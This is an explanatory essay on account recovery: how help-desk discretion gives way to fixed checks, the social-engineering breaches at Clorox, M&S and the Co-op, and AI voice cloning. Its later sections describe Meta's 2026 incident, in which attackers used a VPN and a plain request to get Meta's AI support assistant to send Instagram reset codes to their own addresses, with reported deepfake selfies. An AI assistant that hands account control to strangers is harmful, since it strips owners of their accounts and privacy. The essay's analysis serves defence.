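# AI impersonation and the loss of human exceptions in identity recovery: who bears the cost

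## How people regain an account when the normal login fails

Account recovery means regaining an account after losing the usual means of logging in, such as a password or a phone. Email providers, banks, employers and benefit agencies all need it, because people forget passwords, break phones and lose papers. The last resort has often been a clerk or support agent who could listen to the person's case and let them back in. Impostors can approach the same agent, and AI has made it easier to fake a voice, face or document that might convince the agent. Many institutions are now replacing the agent's judgement with fixed checks, partly because of these AI fakes and partly because of older problems such as ordinary fraud and staff costs.

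### From a lost phone to a support agent

A typical lockout begins when someone loses a bag with her phone in it. She borrows a laptop and types her password correctly, but the site then asks for a code from an app on the phone. Her account uses two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires two different kinds of proof to log in, here a password and a device. If she printed backup codes when she set up 2FA, she can use one to log in. If the codes were in the bag too, she searches the help pages and ends up writing to customer support, where a stranger has to work out whether the account is hers.

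Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) staged this lockout on 71 websites in *We've Disabled MFA for You*. (MFA, or multi-factor authentication, includes 2FA.) They opened accounts, switched on the second factor, waited a week and tried to get back in without it. Where a site had no automatic way in, they told support they had lost a backpack containing a phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts (52%), lost 30, and never heard back about the other 4.

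For 26 of the 37 regained accounts, control of the email address was enough, and four sites restored access at once with no questions. Ten sites accepted only the original second factor or a backup set up in advance. Thirteen asked for identity papers, bank receipts or similar documents, which the researchers declined to send. Some support teams argued that letting the applicant back in would do no harm because the account had barely been used, while others argued that losing it would do her no harm for the same reason. Two sites asked the account's owner to approve the request, which the researchers did themselves because the owner and the applicant had the same email address.

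The 52% is only a rough guide to what real people face. The test accounts were new, free and nearly empty, and real users would often have sent the passport. Every applicant was the rightful owner, so the experiment measures how often owners fail and gives only indirect evidence of how a thief with a stolen mailbox would do.

### Why recovery needs different evidence from login

At an ordinary login, the site checks that whoever is at the keyboard controls an authenticator (something used to log in, such as a password, a phone app or a security key). It does not establish who that person is. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines login as the start of an authenticated session between a person and a system, and identity proofing as collecting and checking information about someone to establish that a claimed identity is real. A pseudonymous forum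 account, for example, can have a very secure login and no identity proofing.

Recovery falls between the two. The owner cannot produce the authenticator, so the institution needs another reason to believe her. It may let an impostor in (a false acceptance) or turn the owner away (a false rejection). With the same evidence, it can usually make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

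Saxe (2021) says in *Account Recovery* that recovery must be at least as secure as the login it replaces, because otherwise attackers will use recovery instead. He had seen the problem with his family's shareholder account, whose password he could never remember. Each year he got in through recovery by giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth.

That standard is hard to meet at a distance. His bank comes close because a clerk at a branch can compare his face with his driving licence. Forgery is possible, but an attacker cannot easily repeat it thousands of times. Reddit, the discussion site, offers backup codes, but someone who loses those along with the password and devices has no recourse. Knowledge-based verification, in which people answer questions about personal details or records, is poor both at keeping impostors out and at letting owners in. In earlier experiments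 that Amft and colleagues review, acquaintances guessed the answers to security questions in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users had forgotten their own answers six months later. It is better never to need recovery, and NIST, whose *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are the US federal standard and set out which recovery methods agencies may use, advises services to encourage people to keep at least two separate means of authentication.

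### What a member of staff can add

In discretionary recovery, staff may weigh the circumstances and depart from the standard checks. They can notice that a surname differs from the record because the applicant has just married, accept a hospital discharge letter that isn't on a list of approved documents, or first help someone whose rent money is in the locked account.

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of this kind of judgement. It covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people face to face and have substantial discretion over what those people receive. Lipsky thought this discretion would survive most attempts to remove it, because some situations are too complicated for written instructions and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Reformers therefore tend to restrict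 discretion in one period and restore it in another. Although support agents work for private companies, they also work through a queue, under rules that do not fit every case, for people who often cannot take their business elsewhere, such as users who cannot move their email to another provider because they are locked out of the mailbox.

Lipsky observed that overloaded workers fall back on routine, stereotypes and favourites, and that exceptions give them room to do so. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects, ordered staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Employees who wanted to protect their usual clientele of elderly, poor white tenants told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Doctors at the Veterans Administration, by contrast,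 used an exception to get patients care. Their hospitals could treat outpatients only for tests before an expected admission, so the doctors apparently listed people who needed outpatient care as future admissions.

Discretion also varies from week to week. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who may depart from the standard rule only a fixed number of times in a given period. The best strategy is to make an exception only when the gain exceeds a threshold, which is the expected value of saving that exception for a later case. With two decisions and one exception left, the threshold equals the average gain from making an exception in the final decision. If most cases are mild and a few are desperate, the caseworker should save exceptions for later.

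In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a type of housing when places there had recently come free, although vacancies have no bearing on the strength of an applicant's case. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, which staffing and intake schedules might explain. Exceptions at a busy support desk could plausibly be uneven in the same way.

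The remaining fault, and the most important one here, is that an agent who is free to believe an unlikely true story can also believe a false one. Security specialists call exploiting this social engineering, which means deceiving a person, usually by winning their trust, into giving up information or access. Callers have repeatedly used it against company help desks. One answer is to keep the discretion but train and authorise the people who exercise it. In identity proofing, NIST calls such a person a "trusted referee", who makes risk-based decisions about applicants unable to meet the normal requirements.

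### What happens when software replaces the clerk

The more common response has been to take the decision away from the clerk. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this change at two Dutch agencies.

Officials handing out student grants once knew many applicants personally and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. Under a law of 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer issued the decision. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Officials also lost discretion over speeding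 fines. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras and a fixed tariff determined most fines, and a missing sign was no longer grounds for a reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, clerks still handle cases, but within the software's templates. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff maintain it or answer questions and complaints. This change removed some prejudice, because software cannot see which applicants came by car. But ignoring relevant circumstances is also arbitrary, they argue, and discretion had passed to the software's designers, who decided how to code vague legal terms. A Dutch court rejected the designers' interpretation of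 the rules on students' travel expenses. In account recovery, the people who choose which documents an upload page accepts decide thousands of cases in advance.

Partial automation may be the worst stage. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions fully supported by software were of better legal quality, while most errors arose where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. A support agent working from a script is in a worryingly similar position. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that full automation is weak in novel situations, which neither the written policy nor the training data covers.

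Bovens and Zouridis propose remedies that include hardship clauses and a guaranteed right to have staff review one's individual situation. The equivalent in account recovery is a manual override, which permits staff to help someone who fails the automatic check. The causes they list also help in judging how much AI explains. They name large caseloads, centralisation, detailed rules and managers who wanted efficiency. They do not list impersonation, and they were writing two decades before cheap voice cloning.

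### The work of proving who you are

Some owners give up trying to recover an account before anyone rejects them. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burden of dealing with government into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out what is available, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from forms, documents and officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

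Account recovery can impose all of these costs. In *Adventures in Recovery Land*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues set up 2FA on 78 popular services and found that 28 did not warn during setup that a person might lose the second factor. Sites commonly put a "forgotten password" link under the login box, but often have no such link for a lost device. These omissions impose a learning cost. Some support forms in the backpack experiment imposed a compliance cost by demanding a phone's serial identifier or an order number, which the applicant may be unable to provide. It is also unpleasant to be treated as a suspected thief when trying to recover one's own photographs.

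Small burdens can have large effects. Moynihan and colleagues report surveys in which 43% of people eligible for a US tax credit for low earners did not know it existed. Reminders from the tax authority led to a 41% increase in take-up among those who had not at first claimed. Almost everyone eligible for universal programmes such as Social Security takes them up, but only about two-thirds do so for food stamps, where officials must check who is eligible. Account recovery always involves a similar check.

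Moynihan and colleagues say that many burdens serve good purposes, and keeping out thieves is surely one. They argue that somebody chooses how much work falls on the institution and how much on the individual. The Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Herd and Moynihan's later book, which it published, adds that burdens often fall on disadvantaged people with the least money and energy to spare. Martin, Delaney and Doyle count processes outside government, such as switching insurers and returning goods, among those that impose such burdens.

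### An invented example

The following invented numbers illustrate how admitting fewer impostors can mean rejecting more owners. Suppose an institution receives 1,000,000 recovery requests a year, 1% of them from impostors. Staff admit 20% of the impostors and reject 2% of the owners. A stricter automatic system would admit 1% of the impostors and reject 8% of the owners.

| Share of impostors | Outcome | Staff decide | Stricter system | Change |
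|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Takeovers | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 fewer |
| 1% | Lockouts | 19,800 | 79,200 | 59,400 more |
| 5% | Takeovers | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 fewer |
| 5% | Lockouts | 19,000 | 76,000 | 57,000 more |

At 1%, the stricter system prevents 1,900 takeovers and adds 59,400 lockouts, about 31 for each takeover prevented. Leaving running costs aside, it is worthwhile only if an average takeover does more than 31 times the harm of an average lockout. That could be true of a brokerage account, where a thief can take everything and a locked-out owner usually waits a few days, but it seems much less likely for a food benefit.

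If AI makes impersonation so easy that impostors send 5% of the requests, the break-even ratio falls to 6, even though neither method has become more or less accurate. In general, if *q* is the impostors' share of requests, the break-even ratio is (1 − *q*)/*q* multiplied by 0.06/0.19, where 0.06 is the increase in the rate of rejecting owners and 0.19 is the decrease in the rate of admitting impostors. The ratio falls to 1 at a share of 24%, and above that the stricter system is worthwhile even if a takeover is no worse than a lockout.

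AI could also change the error rates. If cloned voices doubled the staff's false acceptances to 40%, with impostors still at 1% of requests, the ratio would be about 15. If forged video instead raised the automatic system's false acceptances from 1% to 10%, the ratio would rise to about 59, and the case for the stricter system would weaken. The choice of method therefore depends on which check AI makes easier to fool.

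Suppose a manual override lets everyone the automatic system rejects appeal to the same staff. If the staff make the same errors as before and every rejected impostor appeals, lockouts drop to 1,584, but takeovers rise to 2,080. That is slightly more than under staff alone, so the override cancels the automatic system's entire security gain. However, staff now see 89,100 cases instead of a million and can spend longer on each. If that cut their false acceptances from 20% to 5%, takeovers would fall to 595. An institution gives up this reduction if it uses automation to save wages and spends none of the savings on the appeals desk.

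### Who can end up paying

The ratio of 31 adds up harm without distinguishing who bears it. The person locked out may lose money, time, records or a benefit. Family and friends may lend cash, drive someone to an office or vouch for them. Staff may have to make up for the failures of a system they did not design. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of ethnography at a child welfare agency, found caseworkers doing extra repair work around the agency's algorithms. The institution may lose money to fraud, support wages and departing customers. Charities or the public may pay when a legal aid office, library or relief fund helps someone the institution has turned away.

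This division matters because the institution usually chooses the system. In the invented case with 1% impostors, the institution might bear 20% of the harm from takeovers, through refunds and bad publicity, but only 1% of the harm from lockouts. The stricter system would then be better for the institution if a takeover is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a lockout, but better for everyone together only if a takeover is at least 31 times as bad.

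## Help desks deceived by callers, and what replaced their judgement

An employer chooses the recovery procedure at its help desk and suffers most of the damage if an impostor gets through, so it has a strong reason to tighten the procedure. Three expensive attacks since 2023 began with an outsider posing as an employee.

### What the caller asked Clorox's help desk

Clorox, the American maker of household products, had paid the IT contractor Cognizant for over a decade to run the help desk its employees called when they could not log in. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant over an attack on 11 August 2023. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the complaint describes a caller who posed as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, a login service. The agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network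 first, but the caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said the second factor was not working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls the same day, the desk repeated the resets and changed the phone number that received the account's text-message codes.

Clorox had rules against this. From January 2023, agents were supposed to direct employees to MyID, a tool that let them verify their identity and reset their own passwords. If MyID was down, agents were to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. Clorox alleges that the agent did neither, and also failed to send the emails that would have alerted the employee and the manager. The lawsuit includes three partial transcripts. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes extracts in which the caller mentions having no password and the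 agent offers to provide one. The intruder used the first account to find an employee in IT security, then called again and took over that employee's account in the same way.

Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. To contain it, the company took its systems offline, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand. Sales volume was 6% lower over the following six months. Clorox says it spent $49 million on repairs and puts the total damage at $380 million, though it has a strong incentive to claim the highest figure it can defend. It has recovered $100 million from insurers.

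Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it "for a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's defences inept. Cognizant's reply has some merit, because any large help desk will occasionally let an impostor in, and one bad reset should not be able to stop a manufacturer's production. But it does not explain why the agent skipped the checks.

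In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The law firm Hunton points out in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the court treated password and second-factor resets as critical security functions rather than low-level administration. At this early stage, that was enough to support a claim of gross negligence, which could let Clorox recover more than the contract's limit on damages. The court has not yet decided whether Clorox's account is true.

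On Clorox's account, the agent left out a fixed check, and nobody weighed an unusual story and decided to make an exception. The agent's judgement was therefore not to blame for the attack. The fallback check was also weak, since an outsider can often find out a manager's name and guess a username.

### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op

The impostors who targeted the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) were better prepared. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that intruders got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation". He said they appeared as a particular person, with that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. A third party was involved, but Norman did not name it or say exactly whom the impostors deceived.

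M&S noticed the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its systems to limit the damage. The company lost roughly £10 million in profit a week while its website could not take orders. Shop staff worked extra hours using methods they had not needed for 30 years, and some technical staff slept about three hours a night.

M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries. Its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) are consistent with that estimate. Adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, even with £100 million of insurance money included. Without the insurance, it would have fallen by about £310 million, although other things also affected profit that year. M&S reported another £131.3 million of attack-related costs that adjusted profit excludes.

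Eight days after the M&S break-in, someone impersonated an employee of the Co-op, another British retailer. This impostor did face a fixed check. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's head of digital and information, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the impostor answered security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later the intruder began to misuse it. The Co-op's software raised an alarm within minutes, and the company stopped the intruders from deploying ransomware, but they still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

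An impostor passed knowledge-based verification even though, as far as Elsey's account goes, the staff followed the procedure. The stolen data may weaken the same method at other organisations that ask callers for an address and date of birth. The Co-op's members bear that risk, though they had no say in how its help desk worked.

### How much of this AI explains

These accounts contain no evidence of a synthetic voice or video. Clorox maintains that the attack was unsophisticated and preventable. Norman and Elsey spoke of impostors who knew personal details, and neither mentioned a copied voice. Some callers could have disguised their voices with software without anyone noticing, but they had little need to, because an agent who serves thousands of employees does not know what most of them sound like. A confident caller with the right details can pass as an employee without such software.

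A cloned voice is more useful when the listener knows the real one, as an executive's assistant does, or when software compares the caller with a stored recording. It could also help a criminal who speaks the wrong language or has the wrong accent.

The best incident records come from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which investigates break-ins. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) ranks voice phishing, in which criminals deceive people over the phone, as the second most common way into the organisations Mandiant investigated in 2025. It accounted for 11% of incidents, compared with 32% for software flaws, according to CyberScoop. Email phishing had dropped to 6%, according to Google Cloud's summary of the report, which attributes the shift partly to better automated email defences.

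Criminals were therefore using the phone more, but Mandiant does not attribute this to AI. Google's report says that attackers increasingly use AI, especially early in an attack, but that it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Mandiant describes voice phishing as "a live person steering the conversation", as quoted in the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026). A Mandiant executive told CyberScoop that voice phishing takes more time and requires skill at impersonation, particularly when the target is a help desk.

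These records could understate the use of AI. Investigators may have no recording of the call, and the help-desk agent may not have recognised a good voice clone. Mandiant also sees only the organisations that hire it. Even so, its investigators would be well placed to notice if cloned voices were behind a large share of help-desk break-ins.

The FBI's figures cover a much wider population but are less informative about recovery. Its report on online crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-assisted offences, and it recorded over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, or 71%. All investment scams cost $8.6 billion, so the part with a known link to AI was about 7%. The FBI thinks its AI totals may be too low. They depend on victims recognising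 AI, and some victims will also suspect it where there was none. None of the ten costliest crime categories listed by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, isolates impostors who ring a help desk. The list includes $2.1 billion lost to customer-support fraud, but in those cases the criminal usually poses as the support agent and deceives the customer.

The clearest statement that criminals use cloned voices on help desks comes from Google's cloud security business. In *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, McWalters (2026) reports that attackers clone executives' voices from speeches and earnings calls, then use them in urgent calls to support staff. He cites Google's threat researchers and Mandiant's work with clients, which is a good reason to believe that this happens, but he gives no number of cases or success rate. He also gives no source or breakdown for his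 estimate of about $200 billion in annual losses, and Google sells security services to the companies he is advising.

Sellers of deepfake detectors have a similar interest, and their counts of attempted fraud are a poor measure of harm. One criminal can submit the same forged face a thousand times and fail every time. The count also rises when the seller wins new customers or makes its detector more sensitive.

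AI poses a more direct threat to banks that recognise customers by voice and to services that compare a selfie with a passport photograph, because their software checks the very voice or face that AI can copy. The US federal standard already forbids voice as a biometric. Measuring how much AI adds would take a controlled test that compares how many impostors get in using cloned voices or faces with how many get in using older tricks. Breach records and complaint totals cannot provide that comparison.

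The evidence so far suggests that older kinds of fraud, more than AI, are the reason to tighten recovery at workplace help desks. AI might change this more by reducing the skill and time each call takes than by making voices more convincing. If each attempt requires a skilled criminal to spend an hour on the phone, a company may face a handful of attempts a year. Software that could hold the conversation would remove that limit. McWalters's main remedies, security keys and an end to rewarding agents for speed, would have made just as much sense in 2023.

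### Checks that a caller cannot talk past

A call back is probably the simplest replacement for the agent's judgement. The agent hangs up, rings the employee's number from the personnel records, and resets the account only if the employee answers and confirms the request. This would probably have exposed the Clorox caller at the start. It would be useless if the desk had already changed the number on record, so the number should come from a record that agents cannot edit. A call back also doesn't work for new recruits whose numbers nobody has recorded, or for anyone who has lost their phone, which is one of the main reasons people need help. Each request takes the agent a few more minutes, and the employee has to wait.

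When a reset requires a manager's approval, the agent sends the request to the manager listed in the company directory. The manager contacts the employee, checks that the request is real and approves it before the agent resets the account. This is much more secure than asking the caller for the manager's name, but it works badly for night staff, contractors with no manager in the directory, and anyone whose manager is on holiday. It also leaves most of the checking to the manager. An intruder who already controls the manager's account can approve the request, and cloned voices are a bigger danger here than at the help desk because a manager may take a familiar voice as proof.

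Some help desks leave the decision to identity-checking software. The employee opens a link, photographs a passport or driving licence, and then takes a live selfie, often turning their head or following a prompt. The software looks for signs of forgery, checks that a live person seems to be present and compares the face with the photograph. Attackers may still try to deceive it with forged documents or faces. The company also has to match the name and other details to its own records, because a genuine passport does not show that its holder works there. Employees who lost their identity documents along with their phone cannot start the check. Others fail because they have changed their name, look different from an old photograph or cannot follow the prompts because of a disability, and someone has to review these failures.

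Approval on an enrolled device lets the help desk restore access without comparing voices or faces. The employee registers a second device or security key in advance. If the employee's phone goes missing, the desk sends a request to the other device and restores access once the employee approves it. A security key or a passkey tied to one device is the strongest form, because it does not work on a fake website. McWalters recommends that companies issue these to executives first. That order makes sense if criminals prefer to target executives, but it leaves shop and warehouse workers until last, and they are more likely to share a terminal and to have no company phone. The method does not help an employee who has only one device. The employer pays for spares, and the employee has to keep them somewhere safe.

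A security key also protects an account only as well as the rules for removing it. Clorox's accounts had a second factor, but the help desk reset it several times in one day. Buying security keys is a poor use of money if agents can still cancel them over the phone.

An in-person check is the hardest to defeat remotely. The employee brings a badge or passport to an office, where staff compare the employee's face with the record before a new password is set. A close colleague can vouch for an employee whose papers are missing. M&S required its technical staff to attend in person for a different purpose, while it rebuilt its systems. It banned remote work on them, and everyone involved had to work inside a protected data centre. Norman said this slowed the recovery. A permanent rule requiring in-person resets would be impractical at M&S, because about 50,000 people use its systems and some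 of its contractors may be in India. Remote workers, people with limited mobility and staff at small sites would lose the most time, and they would also pay for travel if their employer did not refund it.

These checks tend to fail together. Someone who loses a bag containing a phone, a driving licence and a security key cannot take a callback, scan a document or approve a request on a device. They can only turn to their manager or travel to the office. An employer that adopts three digital checks may think it has three ways to recover an account, even though none of them would work for that employee.

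Strict checks can still be worth the cost to employers, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company the size of M&S handles one reset a year for each of 50,000 people. A stricter check takes an extra half-hour of paid time, and 5% of employees fail it and lose an eight-hour day. At £20 an hour, the extra half-hours cost £500,000 a year and the lost days £400,000. If a successful attack costs £300 million, the company saves money on average if the check reduces the yearly chance of one by more than 0.3 percentage points.

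The answer is so favourable partly because the employer bears most of the loss from both kinds of error. It would be less favourable for an agency worker who is not paid for the lost day, or for a bank's customer, who has no manager to ring, may have no branch nearby, and does the scanning and waiting unpaid.

### Whether fixed checks protect staff

Fixed checks can also protect honest agents. When a caller claims to be an executive with a deal about to collapse, a junior employee risks a complaint by refusing and might let in a thief by agreeing. If the system does not allow a reset without the second device, the agent can say so, and arguing is pointless. If a reset later turns out to be a mistake, an agent who followed the procedure also has a record of doing so, whereas one who relied on judgement has little to support the decision.

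This is a good reason to take some decisions away from agents, but a written rule alone does not do that. Clorox had one, and since the attack it has served mainly as the standard by which Clorox accuses the agent of failing. Agents may also have other instructions that conflict with the rule. McWalters notes that help desks commonly measure average call time, which encourages staff to put speed ahead of checking identity. An employer that demands careful checks and rewards short calls leaves the agent to resolve the conflict and take the blame for whichever instruction they neglect.

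Better protection comes from changing what the agent can do. The software can block the reset screen until the check succeeds, and the employer can stop timing calls that involve identity checks. The employer should also back agents who turn away a real executive, because staff will quickly learn whether it follows its own policy. Putting an AI system in the agent's role, as Meta has done with its support assistant, spares employees these disputes with callers but does not settle who may grant a reset.

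Agents still have to deal with the rightful owners whom the check rejects. An agent may believe a caller and still be unable to help, which protects the agent from blame for a break-in but exposes them to the caller's anger and distress. Agents could refer these callers to a small team with authority to make exceptions. Its members would need time to speak to a manager or colleague who knows the employee, and a second member could approve each exception so that no one could be pressured into granting it alone. The employer would have to pay for that time, including nights and weekends, when a locked-out employee may have no one else to ask.

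## Meta's AI support assistant and the Instagram takeovers of 2026

Someone locked out of Facebook or Instagram has less leverage than an employee locked out of a work account, whose employer wants them back at work. Meta, which owns both platforms, charges most users nothing, has no personnel records to check them against, and loses little when one of them gives up. In March 2026, the company began offering an AI assistant for account support worldwide. Within weeks, impostors were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts.

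### The help users had before

Two years earlier, 41 US state attorneys general had written to Meta about a surge in hijacked accounts. Their letter, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024), quotes complaints they had received. One person had tried letters, phone calls and appeal forms for two years without a reply. Another had no one to talk to while a hijacker used their personal pictures. Some hijackers bought advertisements that broke Meta's rules, and Meta then banned the account, so the owner had to deal with both the hijacking and the ban with nobody to explain them to.

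The New York attorney general's office received 73 complaints of this kind in 2019. The figure reached 783 by the end of 2023, and another 128 arrived in January 2024. Vermont reported a 740% increase in a year. These numbers show the trend better than the scale of the problem, because few people think to write to an attorney general about Instagram. The rise coincided with Meta's layoffs of about 11,000 employees in November 2022, though the attorneys general said they could not be certain of a connection. They objected to the burden on their own offices and refused to act as Meta's customer service representatives.

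Facebook users who sued Meta that September blamed the layoffs more directly. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the layoffs "decimated" the support team and left hacked users with no help. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed their claims for the time being because they had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). Swift's *US judge rejects Meta defense on hacked Facebook accounts but dismisses claims* (2026) reports that he also rejected Meta's main defence, that those terms blocked the claims. Unlike Clorox, which could sue over a contract for help-desk work, Facebook users first have to show that Meta promised to help them.

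In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that its support had fallen short and announced a central support page, a trial of the AI assistant, better recognition of users' familiar devices and locations, and an optional selfie video to prove identity. Three months later, Meta (2026) released the assistant more widely. It typically replied in under five seconds at any hour and could reset passwords. In selected cases in the US and Canada, it also helped people who could not log in.

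Meta cited speed and convenience as its reasons and did not mention AI impersonation of its support staff. Saving money probably mattered too. The March announcement promised less reliance on outside contractors for policing content, though not for support, and the company laid off thousands of employees in 2026 to offset its spending on AI. But Meta had little discretionary account recovery left to abolish, and for many users the assistant was an addition because the alternative was a form that nobody answered.

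Meta says AI has already improved account recovery. It reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by more than 30% during 2025. This is a relative increase and Meta did not give the starting rate, so the rate could have gone from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. The improvement also came before the assistant's wider release, and Meta attributed it to changes across the whole recovery process.

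### How strangers received the reset links

Meta gave its most detailed account of the failure in letters to state attorneys general. *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska on 5 June, concerns High Touch Support, a tool that helped people locked out of Instagram. A user could ask it to email a password reset link. The system was supposed to compare the address the user gave with the one on the account, and refuse if they differed. Because of a bug, it did not check properly and sent the link to the address the user gave. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and, if the account had no 2FA, log in.

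Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, says this went on from 17 April to 31 May. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May and that day turned off the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding links. It then made the owners of all potentially affected accounts pass a security check before using their accounts again.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of them in Maine. Nebraska had 37 affected people, a figure Meta called an upper bound. It counts people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account a stranger had probably entered, but some of those logins may have been by the owners. The total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason.

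*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) describes internal documents with a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts. Intruders breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The attackers may have reset the passwords of the other 14,000 but been unable to log in because of 2FA. That would fit the correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), which says that attackers also tried password resets on accounts with 2FA.

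Meta claims that 2FA kept the intruders out, and the hackers who published the method said it failed against every account with a second factor, according to Krebs on Security (2026). But the researcher Jane Manchun Wong claims that someone hacked one of her accounts despite 2FA, after Meta had announced a fix, Android Authority reports. The attacker may have used a different method. Since both Meta and the hackers say that 2FA worked, it probably did in most cases, but Wong's report is a reason not to treat the protection as complete.

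The date of the fix is also in dispute. A Meta spokesman said on Monday 1 June that the company had already solved the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the hackers' channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

### A bug or a persuaded chatbot

Press reports present the same events as the deception of a chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, describes a video in which a hacker gives the assistant a target's username and asks it to link a new email address. According to Krebs on Security, the hacker first used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town. The hacker then began a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant, which sent a one-time code to the new address.

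Meta replied that the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. Meta describes a reset link and the video shows a code, but the two accounts are compatible. The assistant passed on a request that it had no reason to receive, and the software behind it failed to block the request. "Persuaded" is a poor description, because the hacker in the video told no story about a stolen bag and met no objections. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the method barely counted as an attack on the AI, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could give away an account in a single step.

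Meta's explanation does not reduce its responsibility, since it built both the assistant and the code behind it, but the explanation does affect the remedy. Training could make an assistant more likely to refuse strangers, but it would still make mistakes, and attackers could keep rephrasing a request until it worked. A few lines of ordinary code that compare two email addresses give the same answer however the request is worded. Meta had such a check but evidently had not tested it well enough on this route.

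Human agents might not have done better. A security executive quoted in TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram’s AI To Leak Your Log In Details* argues that a person might eventually notice something odd, whereas an AI continues the conversation. By Clorox's account, though, nobody at its help desk noticed anything. More importantly, a careless agent endangers only the accounts that agent handles, and the next caller may reach someone more careful. Instagram's attackers all reached the same software, so a request that worked for one of them worked for anyone who copied it from a messaging channel. The takeovers averaged about 450 a day over 45 days, although MacRumors (2026) reports that they increased once the method became public.

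An AI assistant can do useful work at a support desk without the power to change the address that controls an account. It can answer at any hour, in the user's own language, and find the right form for someone who does not know its name. It could also collect the evidence and leave the decision to a fixed check or a trained member of staff. The user would wait longer than five seconds, but many of the people who wrote to the attorneys general had waited months.

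There is only weak evidence that attackers used AI impersonation in the takeovers. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) says that attackers who met stronger checks "apparently" made deepfake videos of their targets from Instagram photographs. MacRumors also says that AI defeated selfie checks in some cases. Both are secondary reports, and neither Meta's letter to Nebraska nor its notice to users mentions forged selfies. The claim is plausible, because Meta had recently added selfie videos as a recovery option and attackers can often find photographs of a person's face on Instagram. But attackers needed only an email address and a typed request to exploit the failure that Meta describes.

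### Accounts taken and help withdrawn

Some hackers took short usernames, which they claimed could be resold for more than half a million dollars. Others used stolen accounts to reach an audience, posting political messages from the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017, and from the account of a senior figure in the US Space Force.

Less prominent victims risked losing their privacy as well as their accounts. An intruder could read direct messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, and sometimes enter a linked Facebook account, though Meta says it does not know what anyone looked at. Impostors could also use the stolen details to impersonate victims elsewhere, a risk the Co-op's members also faced. According to the entry in Maine, Meta offered victims no identity theft protection, so they would have to deal with any later identity theft themselves.

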